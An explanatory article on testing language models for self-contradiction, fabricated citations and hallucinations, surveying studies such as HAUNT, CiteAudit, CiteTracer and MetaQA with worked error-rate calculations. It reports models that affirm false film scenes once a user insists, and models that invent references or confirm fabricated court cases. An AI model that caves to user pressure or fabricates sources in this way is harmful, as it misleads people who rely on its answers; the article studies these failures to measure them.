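Mündler and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, set the pattern for much later work. They had a model write a description of a topic and then tested it sentence by sentence. From each sentence they extracted a subject and a relation and left the rest blank, as in

    (Tarnholm Bridge, opened in, ___)

They then gave the same model the text before the sentence and asked it to write a next sentence that filled the gap. This solved the pairing problem because the two sentences had the same context and were about the same thing. To find contradictions, the researchers gave a judging model the context and both sentences, asked it to explain whether they conflicted, and then asked for a yes or no answer.

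Human annotators also labelled the pairs and found contradictions for 15.7% of sentences from GPT-4, 17.7% from ChatGPT, 19.0% from Llama 2 70B, and 22.9% from Vicuna 13B, a small open model. The second sentence in each pair was not part of the original text, so these figures don't measure how many contradictions a reader would find there. The test is closer to repeated sampling than to a search for contradictions within one answer.

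For ChatGPT, 35.2% of the contradictions could not be verified using online text. A tester who relied only on web searches would probably have missed many of these.

The researchers scored the judging models by precision, the share of reported contradictions that are real, and recall, the share of real contradictions that the judge reports. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. With ChatGPT as the judge, the F1 score was around 80%.

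The next table compares four judges on the same text by ChatGPT. The last column is calculated by multiplying the true rate of 17.7% by recall and dividing by precision.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% | 15.9% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.3% | 45.8% | 8.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 90.0% | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The choice of judge alone could change the measured rate by a factor of more than three. ChatGPT comes closest to the true rate only because its false alarms and missed contradictions nearly cancel out. GPT-4's measured rate would be less accurate, but it would be the better judge for a tester who wants a list of real contradictions.

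### Contradictions in newer models

The models in that study are now old. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested newer ones on 350 families of five questions. Each family has a base question, such as whether cats are mammals, and four reformulations, such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly.

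| Model | Base questions correct | Families passed |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |

Part of the gap between the columns arises because a model must answer all five questions in a family correctly to pass. If GPT-5.4-mini had a 98.9% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would have passed about 95% of families. It passed only 60.3%, so the reformulations clearly made the questions harder for it. It did worst on contrapositives, which turn "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". It was consistent on 72.4% of these, compared with 98.7% of questions that changed only the surface wording.

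The test's results also depend heavily on how it treats uncertainty. Models could answer "Cannot be determined", and when Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, it gave that answer to 119 of 250 questions about "all" and "some". All 119 answers were wrong, and the share of families it passed in that category fell from 92% to 20%. The researchers call this excessive hedging. But "Cannot be determined" is a claim that the premises do not determine the answer, so it contradicts a "yes" to an equivalent question, whereas "I don't know" would not.

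Other work on paraphrases has produced mixed results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but individual answers often switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. The mismatch rate does not count cases in which a model gives two different wrong answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases, but ten pairs are too few to rank the models.

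*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied contradictions within one answer by asking models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The judge, o4-mini, extracted passages likely to conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. GPT-5 had 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in every eleven stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52 and Grok 4 had 0.67. The error categories also include changes of tone and anachronisms, such as an iPhone in Victorian London, so the rates for strict self-contradiction are probably lower. But the judge could compare only the passages it had extracted, so it would have missed contradictions elsewhere.

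Longer tests find more contradictions. In simulated story worlds that ran for 20 steps, stopping at step 10 would have missed 36.9% of the contradictions in one group of models and 56.1% in another, according to *When Stories Evolve* (2026). If contradictions appeared at a constant rate, stopping halfway would miss 50%, so these figures are not strong evidence that models become less consistent as a story goes on. They do show that testers should compare models on stories of the same length.

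### When a user insists

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, examined whether conversational pressure can make a model affirm something it had denied. Their audit, called HAUNT, used 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels and had three steps:

1. The model writes two true and two false statements about the plot of each work.
2. The model sees the same statements without their labels and answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" to whether each event occurs.
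3. In a conversation, a user describes the two false events as favourite scenes, and a judging model decides whether the reply accepts that they occur.

The researchers also ran a simpler test with the same films. After discussing a film with the model, the user asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?", and then insisted that the film had an explicit reference. The next table gives the film results. The second column leaves out "I don't know" answers, and the last one counts every film for which the model had affirmed such a scene by that point.

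| Model | Own statements labelled consistently | Own false scenes affirmed | Hitler scene affirmed when first asked | Affirmed by second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% | 58.5% | 77.3% |

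A model that labels its own statements consistently does not necessarily resist pressure. Claude Opus 4 had the second-lowest labelling score but was the hardest to sway. GPT-5 had the highest labelling score and rejected most of its own false scenes, but it affirmed a Hitler scene in about two-thirds of films. A search of the films' dialogue found the name "Hitler" in only 11.6% of them.

The last column is cumulative, so it can only rise. A more useful figure is how often a model later affirmed the scene when it had not done so at first. This rate was 45% for DeepSeek, 40% for GPT-5, 11% for Gemini, 8% for Grok and 2% for Claude. These figures only approximate the rate of self-contradiction, because not every first reply was a clear denial and a few films do contain such a scene.

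A model can resist pressure and still be inaccurate. Of the films whose dialogue does mention Hitler or the Nazis, Claude Opus 4 affirmed a reference in only 30%, while GPT-5 did so in 89%. Claude's low rate therefore reflects some tendency not to confirm such scenes, whether or not they exist.

Whether giving way to a user counts as self-contradiction depends on what the model said earlier. A model that denies a scene and then describes it in the same conversation, without withdrawing the denial, meets the definition. The main HAUNT test is less direct, because the model labels a scene false in one task and affirms it in another. Answering "No" when asked whether the scene occurs is an ordinary assertion, unlike writing a false statement on request. Models had answered "No" in step 2 to most of the false scenes they later affirmed, so these cases are contradictions between prompts. But the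 prompts are not equivalent, because the user in step 3 assumes the scene exists. The result is therefore better evidence that a model will go along with a user than that it is unsure of the facts.

Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that, without the true answer, they can't tell whether an apparent failure is a model abandoning a correct denial or correcting an earlier mistake. The five models agreed fairly well on which statements were true, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was higher for Hollywood films (0.76) than for Bollywood films (0.59), so the labels are probably less reliable for Bollywood films.

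In a smaller test on 162 of the most-cited research papers, models resisted false claims well, but these papers are so famous that the result is weak evidence of how models handle obscure ones. All five models date from 2025. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, the university's account of the study, adds that the chatbots' web versions may behave differently from the versions tested.

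### How judging errors distort the rate

When contradictions are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can overwhelm the real ones. Let *π* be the true share of contradictory pairs, *s* the judge's recall, and *f* the share of compatible pairs that it wrongly reports. The measured rate is then

    m = sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose an answer yields 780 pairs of claims, two of which are contradictory. A judge that catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about ten pairs, eight of them incorrectly. The measured contradiction rate is about 1.3%, roughly five times the true rate. Pairing only claims about the same subject reduces this problem because it removes many compatible pairs before judging.

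If a tester knows *s* and *f* from pairs that people have labelled, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

    π = (m − f) / (s − f)

The correction is reliable only if the labelled pairs resemble the test pairs. A judge that performs well on short factual answers may do worse on long stories or polite conversation.

HAUNT used Mistral Large as the judge, and none of the five tested models came from the same company. The judge's F1 score against human labels was 0.82 for replies to the first question about Hitler, 0.91 for replies to the second prompt, and 0.93 for replies about the false scenes. For the false scenes, the researchers checked 100 replies. For each model, these included ten that the judge had classed as affirming a scene and ten that it had classed as rejecting one.

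That sample is large enough to show that DeepSeek and Gemini gave way far more often than Claude, but too small to establish Claude's exact rate. If the judge had missed an affirmation in 5% of the Claude replies it classed as rejections, a check of ten would have found no errors 60% of the time. Claude's true rate could then be nearly five percentage points higher than the measured rate. Measuring a rare failure requires people to check many more of the replies the judge passed.

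## What counts as a fabricated citation and how it is measured

A reference can be wrong in three ways. It may name a work that does not exist, which makes it a fabricated citation. It may name a real work but give a wrong author, year or other detail. Or it may be accurate but name a work that does not support the statement citing it.

A citation to a real work can be wrong without being fabricated. Suppose R. Lindqvist published "Load Tests on the Tarnholm Bridge" in 2009. A model that dates the article to 2011 has given a wrong detail, and one that cites it as evidence that the bridge opened in 1931 has misused it if the article discusses only load tests.

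Each fault needs its own test oracle. A catalogue search can show whether a work exists, and comparing the citation with the catalogue entry can reveal wrong details. To detect misuse, the tester must obtain the work and judge whether it entails the statement, which is slower and more prone to errors of judgement. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes misuse as more common than invented titles. Mohammad Hosseini, a research-integrity specialist quoted in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), also considers inaccurate or biased citations the larger problem. Neither gives a measured rate, and the verifiers described below do not check for misuse.

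### Where studies draw the line

Studies disagree about when a wrong detail makes a citation fabricated. Four of them, all from 2026, use these rules:

- **The Lancet audit:** Topaz and colleagues checked published medical papers and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they called a reference fabricated if they could not find it in any of four databases. If the work existed but the reference carried the wrong identifier, they called it a reference error.
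- **The arXiv study:** Zhao and colleagues looked only at whether the title exists.
- **CiteAudit:** Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, call a reference fake if its title, authors, venue, year or identifier conflicts with the record, apart from ordinary variations.
- **CiteTracer:** Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, use three classes. "Real" allows differences of format, "hallucinated" covers an error in any field, and "potential" covers cases that the evidence does not settle.

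The next table applies these rules to some hard cases. The identifier in the second and third rows might be a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to a document's web page.

| Reference | Lancet audit | arXiv study | CiteAudit | CiteTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real title, invented authors | Not fabricated | Not counted | Fake | Hallucinated |
| Real title, another paper's identifier | Reference error | Not counted | Fake | Hallucinated |
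| Invented title, another paper's identifier | Fabricated | Counted | Fake | Hallucinated |
| Real report that no database lists | Usually not checked | May be counted | Fake unless a web search finds it | Potential |

A citation with a real title but invented authors normally counts as having a wrong detail rather than as a fabrication, because the work exists. But this depends on how distinctive the title is. Many works could be called "Bridge Inspection", so finding one with that title does not show that the cited work exists. For short titles, a verifier should also require the authors or the year to match.

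The verifier has to look up the title separately even when the DOI works, because a model can attach a valid DOI to an invented title or the wrong DOI to a real one.

Cited reports that are not indexed need a third verdict, "unresolved", because a tester who can choose only "real" or "fake" will misclassify some of them. It is better to publish the unresolved share separately so that readers can see how much the fabrication rate could change.

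### How a verifier works

A typical verifier works as follows:

1. Split the reference into fields, such as title, authors, year and DOI.
2. If there is a DOI, follow it and retrieve the record.
3. Search several databases for the title.
4. Compare the title, authors and year with the closest records.
5. Accept the reference if the similarity is above a threshold.
6. Send doubtful cases to a person.

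Splitting references is hard when they come from a PDF. Li, Lin and Ma note that existing tools drop entries and cut author lists and titles in the wrong place, which can make a real work impossible to find. CiteTracer uses a language model to recheck the extracted text against an image of the page. A fuzzer can avoid most of these problems by asking the target model for references in BibTeX, which labels each field.

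The verifier needs several databases because each one has gaps. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for 497 real papers. It found 216 of the 247 papers on artificial intelligence but only 22 of the 250 on quantum computing. A verifier that relied on DBLP alone would have labeled 91% of the quantum computing papers fabricated.

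CiteTracer starts with the sources that take the fewest resources to search. It checks a store of earlier results, then any links in the reference, then eight scholarly databases or search services, and finally the open web. It stops as soon as the evidence supports a verdict of "real", since one good match is enough to show that a work exists. Fabricated references take the longest to check because a verifier can conclude that a work is missing only after trying every source.

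The comparison step first removes harmless differences, such as capital letters, punctuation and abbreviated journal names. It then calculates a similarity score, which can be as simple as the share of words in the cited title that also appear in the title on record. Suppose a model cites the invented article "Thermal Fatigue in Riveted Truss Bridges" and the closest real title is "Thermal Fatigue in Welded Truss Bridges". Five of the six words match, so the score is 0.83. Rao and Callison-Burch required an overlap of at least 0.85 when they searched by title, so this reference would fail.

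Adding the word "Railway" to both titles would raise the score to 6/7 (0.86), and the invented article would pass. With this score and threshold, any title of seven or more words can pass with one word replaced, even if the new word changes the subject. A stricter threshold would catch the substitution but reject more real works with misspelt or shortened titles. Checking the authors and year helps, provided the verifier allows for initials and for preprints that appeared a year before the journal version.

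Most titles that fail a first search are not fabricated. Zhao and colleagues could not match 4.9% of references in their first pass. They then used a language model to remove entries that were unlikely to be academic works and to extract titles more accurately, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54% before they searched Google Scholar.

Databases can also contain fabricated works. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists. A verifier should therefore look for a record of the work itself, not just evidence that someone has cited it.

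CiteTracer classified 97.1% of 2,450 test references correctly, but most of these were real references in which the researchers had deliberately changed a field. It also detected 97.1% of 957 references that conference chairs had identified as fabricated. The second set contained no real references, so that result does not measure how often CiteTracer wrongly flags real references in ordinary papers.

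### Errors in references to real papers

Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often models get the details wrong when a user asks for a reference to a real paper. They chose 931 papers on artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were popular, some had few citations, and some were so recent that the models had probably not seen them in training.

The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each paper, or both authors if there were only two, and asked for a BibTeX entry. All three models could search the web. Each model answered once per paper, which produced 2,793 entries.

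The researchers scored up to nine fields in each entry, skipping any that did not apply. They accepted details from any legitimate version of a paper, such as a preprint or a journal article. Of the 23,103 fields scored, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing and 3.5% were partly correct. Another 1.0% came from a different work or the wrong version, and 1.8% had no identifiable source.

| Field | All papers | Popular | Few citations | Recent |
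|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry type | 91.1% | 99.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 87.6% | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
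| All fields | 83.6% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The author figures overstate accuracy because the prompt included the first author's name and the scoring checked only that surname. When the researchers required every surname to match, accuracy fell to about 80%. The prompt also included the title, and most title errors were partial matches.

Web search did not make up for the models' lack of training on recent papers, but the three models differed widely. Gemini got 83.4% of fields right for these papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude.

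Only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. Entries had 8.3 scored fields on average, so about 23% would have been fully correct if errors had been independent. Errors therefore clustered in certain entries. Rao and Callison-Burch found that mistakes in the entry type, author or year often came with mistakes in the venue and DOI, which suggests that the model sometimes described a different work.

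Every prompt named a real paper, so these results measure wrong details rather than fabricated citations. The models left out the DOI in 16.0% of cases and gave one that did not fully match in another 8.5%, so a verifier should not treat a missing or mismatched DOI as proof of fabrication.

The researchers then tested their tool clibib as a remedy. It fetches a paper's record from the Zotero Translation Server, a service that extracts bibliographic data from web pages and identifiers. When a model first wrote an entry and then revised it against this record, the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and that of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision seldom introduced new errors, with a regression rate of 0.8%. Letting the model search and use clibib in a single stage produced smaller gains and a regression rate of 4.8%.

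The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because clibib also supplied many of the reference answers. If a Zotero record contained a mistake, a model that copied the mistake could have received credit. The researchers compared many records with DBLP or PubMed, a database of medical literature, but had no comparable database for materials science.

### What CiteAudit adds

CiteAudit provides a public set of 9,442 labelled references and a tool for checking them. One part combines 3,586 real references with 2,500 fakes. Shi and colleagues made the fakes by altering real references, replacing key words in titles, adding non-existent authors, changing years and inventing DOIs. The other part has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones that the researchers collected from papers and other scholarly records.

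Together, the two parts show whether a verifier that does well on artificial errors also does well on natural ones. The table gives the share of real references that each checker wrongly flagged and its precision (the share of its flags that were right). The shares of real references flagged are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Checker | Real references flagged, artificial set | Real references flagged, natural set | Precision, artificial set | Precision, natural set |
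|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's tool | 3.8% | 5.2% | 94.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% | 78.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 47.7% | 100.0% | 21.0% |
| GPTZero | 17.4% | 47.0% | 74.4% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% | 42.4% | 31.6% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial set is realistic because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught about 72% of the fakes in both parts. But that comparison leaves out the real references. GPTZero's false alarms on those nearly tripled, and GPT-5.2 went from flagging none to flagging almost half. Results on artificial errors are therefore a poor guide to how often a checker will reject genuine works.

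The labels also count a real paper with one invented co-author as fake, just like a paper that doesn't exist. To measure the rate of fabricated citations, a tester would first have to separate these cases.

### How base rates affect precision

A detector's precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of fakes in the test set. Gemini 3 Pro caught 75.2% of the fakes in both sets, and its false-alarm rate hardly changed. But its precision fell from 78.6% on the artificial set to 46.0% on the natural one, because fakes made up 41% of the artificial set and only 14% of the natural one.

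If *π* is the base rate, and *s* and *f* are again the recall and the false-alarm rate, then

    precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The share of a verifier's flags that are correct depends on how common fabrications are. For example, a verifier might catch 95% of fabrications and wrongly flag 1% of real works. If 2% of 10,000 references are fabricated, it catches 190 of the 200 fabrications and wrongly flags 98 of the 9,800 real works, so about 66% of its 288 flags are correct. If half of the references are fabricated, it catches 4,750 fabrications and wrongly flags 50 real works, so about 99% of its flags are correct.

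Both situations can occur in fuzzing. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a press release, describes a preprint in which 26 language models fabricated 55% of the medical references that researchers requested. At that rate, nearly all of this verifier's flags would be right. But if a better model fabricated one reference in 1,000, only about 9% of the flags would be right. A fixed verifier's flags become less reliable as the models under test improve.

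Checking the 288 flagged references with a second verifier that has the same error rates would leave about one of the 98 false alarms, if its mistakes were independent of the first verifier's. They are unlikely to be independent, because a report missing from one database is often missing from others. A person who can contact the publisher or find the report in a library provides a more independent check.

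### Why two audits of published papers differ

Fabricated citations are much rarer in published papers than in raw model output, because many authors check their references or do not use a language model to find them. As a result, a larger share of the citations flagged as fabricated are false alarms. The Lancet audit and the arXiv study handled these false alarms differently and reached very different totals.

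| | Lancet audit | arXiv study |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million medical papers from PubMed Central | 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2020 to 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| Method | Identify individual fabricated references | Estimate the rise in unmatched titles |
| Result | 4,046 over the whole period | 146,932 in 2025 |

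arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN mainly host preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review, and these explain only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical and biological papers, added 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone. That is twice as many as the Lancet audit found in the same archive in over three years.

The comparison of totals is also misleading because 146,932 is an estimate, not a count of cases among the 111 million references. Zhao and colleagues used a 10% sample of PubMed Central. The sample averages fewer than 300,000 references a month, which at their estimated rate of 0.27% would yield about 800 fabrications a month, so the monthly figure of 8,140 appears to be scaled up to the whole archive. They also assumed that the trends up to August would continue to the end of the year.

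Rates compare the two studies more fairly. In late 2025, the Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references. The arXiv study's rate for PubMed Central is about 20 times higher.

One likely reason is that the Lancet audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references, so this rule excluded 23% of them. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another work's identifier. A reader's comment below the Retraction Watch article suggests that publishers' or archives' software attached many of these identifiers through faulty matching. The comment is weak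 evidence, but the rule would probably exclude many fabricated references however the identifiers were attached.

The Lancet audit also used a series of filters to avoid false alarms, because wrongly flagging just 1% of its 97.1 million references would have produced nearly a million of them. The researchers estimated that 91% of their flags were right, but Practical Neurology reports that they did not estimate how many fabrications they missed. The count of 4,046 is therefore best read as a list of mostly real fabrications, not as an estimate of the total.

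Zhao and colleagues estimated the overall rate of fabrication without deciding which individual references were fabricated. They took the share of unmatched titles before language models came into wide use as the normal rate of matching errors, and counted any later increase as fabrication. For example, if 0.50% of titles had no match before and 0.77% had none later, the estimated fabrication rate would be 0.27%.

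This approach avoids the problem of individual false alarms but assumes that the normal error rate stays constant. If ordinary matching errors had risen by 0.1 percentage points, they would account for more than a third of the estimated increase in PubMed Central. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, which supports the assumption. On arXiv, the increase was also larger in subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of language-model use, although the correlation was moderate (0.44).

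Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It misses invented authors attached to real titles, and it accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, even though those papers may all have copied the same fabrication.

A later audit by the Lancet team also found a low rate. According to Business News This Week, the team checked 21.6 million references with DOIs in science, engineering and computing papers and flagged 1,135 (about 0.005%) as fabricated. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8% of them. But this audit also left out references without an identifier, so it does not show whether excluding them explains the low rates.

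Checking a random sample of the references that the Lancet audit excluded would help settle the matter. If the arXiv study's rate is right and the Lancet audit missed few fabrications among the references it checked, about 1.1% of the excluded references from late 2025 should be fabricated. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about 11. If almost none turned up, either the Lancet filters removed many real fabrications or the arXiv study's estimate is too high.

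## Whether contradiction reveals fabrication

When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is false, so a tester can calculate a minimum error rate without knowing any of the right answers. Using contradictions to find fabrications also requires assuming that a model's fabrications change from one answer to the next. Experiments support this assumption for many fabrications, but models repeat others unchanged every time.

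### What a contradiction proves

The argument from contradiction to error has three premises:

1. The two prompts ask the same thing, so the same answers are correct for both.
2. A judge reports that the model's two answers contradict each other.
3. The judge is right.

If all three premises hold, at least one answer is false. A paraphrase that changes the meaning of the question violates the first premise, and a judge that treats "May 1931" as contradicting "1931" violates the third.

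For a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two contradictory answers is wrong. Let *c* be the share of pairs that contradict each other and *b* the share in which both answers are wrong. The average error rate is then

    e = c/2 + b

If 20% of paired answers to yes-or-no questions contradict each other, the error rate is at least 10%, because exactly one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong. It could be as high as 90%, because both answers could be wrong in the other 80% of pairs. For open questions, the minimum is the same but the maximum is 100%, because contradictory answers can both be wrong, as "1928" and "1931" are for a bridge that opened in 1935.

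False alarms lower the minimum error rate that the contradictions imply. If 38% of the reported contradictions were false alarms, as in the sample that Cho and colleagues checked, only 12.4% of pairs would really be contradictory, and the minimum error rate would fall from 10% to 6.2%.

Collecting more answers to the same question can raise the minimum share that must be wrong. Suppose ten answers to a question with one correct answer split into groups of six, three and one. At most six can be right, so at least four are wrong. All ten may be wrong, since the size of a group doesn't show that its answer is right. Counting pairs gives a lower minimum of 30%, which is half the 60% of pairs that clash (27 of 45).

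### The instability hypothesis

Many detection methods assume that invented answers vary across repeated samples, while known answers stay stable. If the training data stated a fact many times, the model probably assigns most of the probability to one answer. If the data contained nothing on the subject, many names or dates may be about equally plausible, so the samples will differ.

Semantic entropy relies on the idea that contradiction reveals fabrication. Its partial success at separating wrong answers from right ones shows that the idea is often but not always correct. A model may consistently repeat a falsehood that was common in its training data, or give varying answers about a real but obscure work.

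SelfCheckGPT applies the hypothesis by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how far the new answers support the original one. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this fails. A model stated the popular myth that people typically use about 10% of their brains. Most of the new answers repeated it, so SelfCheckGPT gave the claim a hallucination score of only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

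### How MetaQA tests an answer

Yang and colleagues designed MetaQA to catch such cases by changing the answer instead of repeating the question. The target model carries out every step itself:

1. It answers the question in a short, complete sentence.
2. It writes several synonymous variants of the answer, which keep its meaning, and several antonymous variants, which deny it.
3. It judges each variant separately, replying "Yes" if the variant is true, "No" if it is false, or "Not sure".
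4. MetaQA gives each reply a score and takes the average.

If the original answer is correct, the model should accept the synonymous variants and reject the antonymous ones. Each violation scores 1, each expected reply scores 0, and "Not sure" scores 0.5. Here is a made-up example with four variants of "The Tarnholm Bridge opened in 1931":

| Variant | Expected reply | Model's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
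| "1931 was the year the Tarnholm Bridge opened" | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| "The Tarnholm Bridge first opened in 1931" | Yes | No | 1 |
| "The Tarnholm Bridge did not open in 1931" | No | Yes | 1 |
| "1931 was not the year the Tarnholm Bridge opened" | No | Not sure | 0.5 |

The average is 2.5/4, or 0.625. The researchers' default threshold is 0.5, so MetaQA would report a hallucination.

The claim about the brain scored 0.75. The model repeated the myth when asked the question but rejected it when asked to check restatements of it. MetaQA can therefore catch a stable falsehood if the model is better at checking the claim than at answering the question. If the model accepts the claim in both tasks, MetaQA misses it.

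The same example contains an invalid mutant. One of the supposed denials was "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", which agrees with the original claim. The model rejected this sentence, and MetaQA counted the rejection as evidence for the claim.

### MetaQA's results against SelfCheckGPT

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,582 questions from three sets. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, HotpotQA requires a model to combine several facts, and FreshQA includes questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. The researchers updated the accepted answers to 238 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions because some correct answers were missing and some listed answers were out of date.

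The table gives the precision and recall of each method in detecting GPT-4o's false answers.

| Question set | MetaQA precision | MetaQA recall | SelfCheckGPT precision | SelfCheckGPT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (updated) | 73.9% | 45.9% | 61.5% | 21.6% |
| HotpotQA | 75.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 46.5% |
| FreshQA | 60.0% | 47.1% | 57.1% | 23.5% |
| Average | 69.9% | 50.4% | 62.5% | 30.6% |

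MetaQA did better on every set but still missed about half of the false answers. GPT-4o answered about 18% of the TruthfulQA questions (roughly 147) falsely. At the rates in the table, MetaQA would catch about 68 of these and wrongly flag about 24 correct answers.

MetaQA also had the higher average F1 score on the three other models. The gains in F1 ranged from 0.154 to 0.368. For Mistral 7B, the score rose from 0.205 to 0.435.

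The comparison may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which depends on random variation between samples. The paper reports that SelfCheckGPT worked best at a temperature of 0.5, but also that all models ran at 0.1. At 0.1, the model in the earlier temperature example would answer "1931" more than 99.99% of the time, so repeating the question would reveal almost nothing. MetaQA needs less randomness because it varies the wording. In a test on GPT-3.5, its performance fell as the temperature rose.

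With GPT-4o, an ordinary answer used about 104 tokens, while MetaQA used 1,586 and SelfCheckGPT 1,888. A fuzzer that ran MetaQA on every answer could therefore test far fewer prompts with the same number of tokens.

### Asking a model about its own references

Comparing answers is harder with citations, because two different reading lists do not contradict each other. If a model recommends one article on bridges today and another tomorrow, both may exist. To get a contradiction, the tester has to pick one reference and ask further questions about it.

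Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, did this with works on computer science. They chose 200 topics from a standard classification of the field and asked each of six models for five existing titles per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They classed a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the automatic label on at least 99. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for Llama 2 13B.

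The researchers compared two ways of testing a title without a search:

- **Direct questions** ask whether the work exists. The model answers ten times, and the score is the share of answers that say yes. The researchers tried three wordings.
- **Indirect questions** ask who wrote the work. The model answers three times in separate sessions, so it can't copy an earlier reply. The same model then estimates how far each pair of author lists overlaps, and the score is the average overlap.

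"Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", for example, was attributed to Mark Braverman and three co-authors in one reply and to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another, with no names in common.

Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. For GPT-4 the two were about equal. The chance that a real title scored higher than an invented one was 0.878 with indirect questions and 0.887 with the best direct question. Combining the two approaches gave the best result for every model, but neither approach worked well on the smaller Llama models.

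Asking a model directly whether a source exists can fail because some models tend to say yes to almost anything. In an extreme example from *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 whether various court cases were real. It recognised at least 99% of real cases, but it confirmed 66% of invented Supreme Court cases and 97% of invented district court cases. A tester who asked only about real cases would have found its answers stable and accurate.

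Asking for authors avoids this problem, but the result is harder to interpret. If two replies name different authors, at least one reply is wrong, assuming both lists are complete. The work may still exist, however. For example, a model might give a real title, such as Lindqvist's "Load Tests on the Tarnholm Bridge", but name a different author each time because few texts mention the article. Conflicting answers are therefore only statistical evidence that the model invented the work.

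A model can also answer consistently about a reference it invented. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 always named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, two of three replies named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. The researchers examined 30 titles classed as invented from each of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. One title from each model received a perfect consistency score, and both closely resembled real titles.

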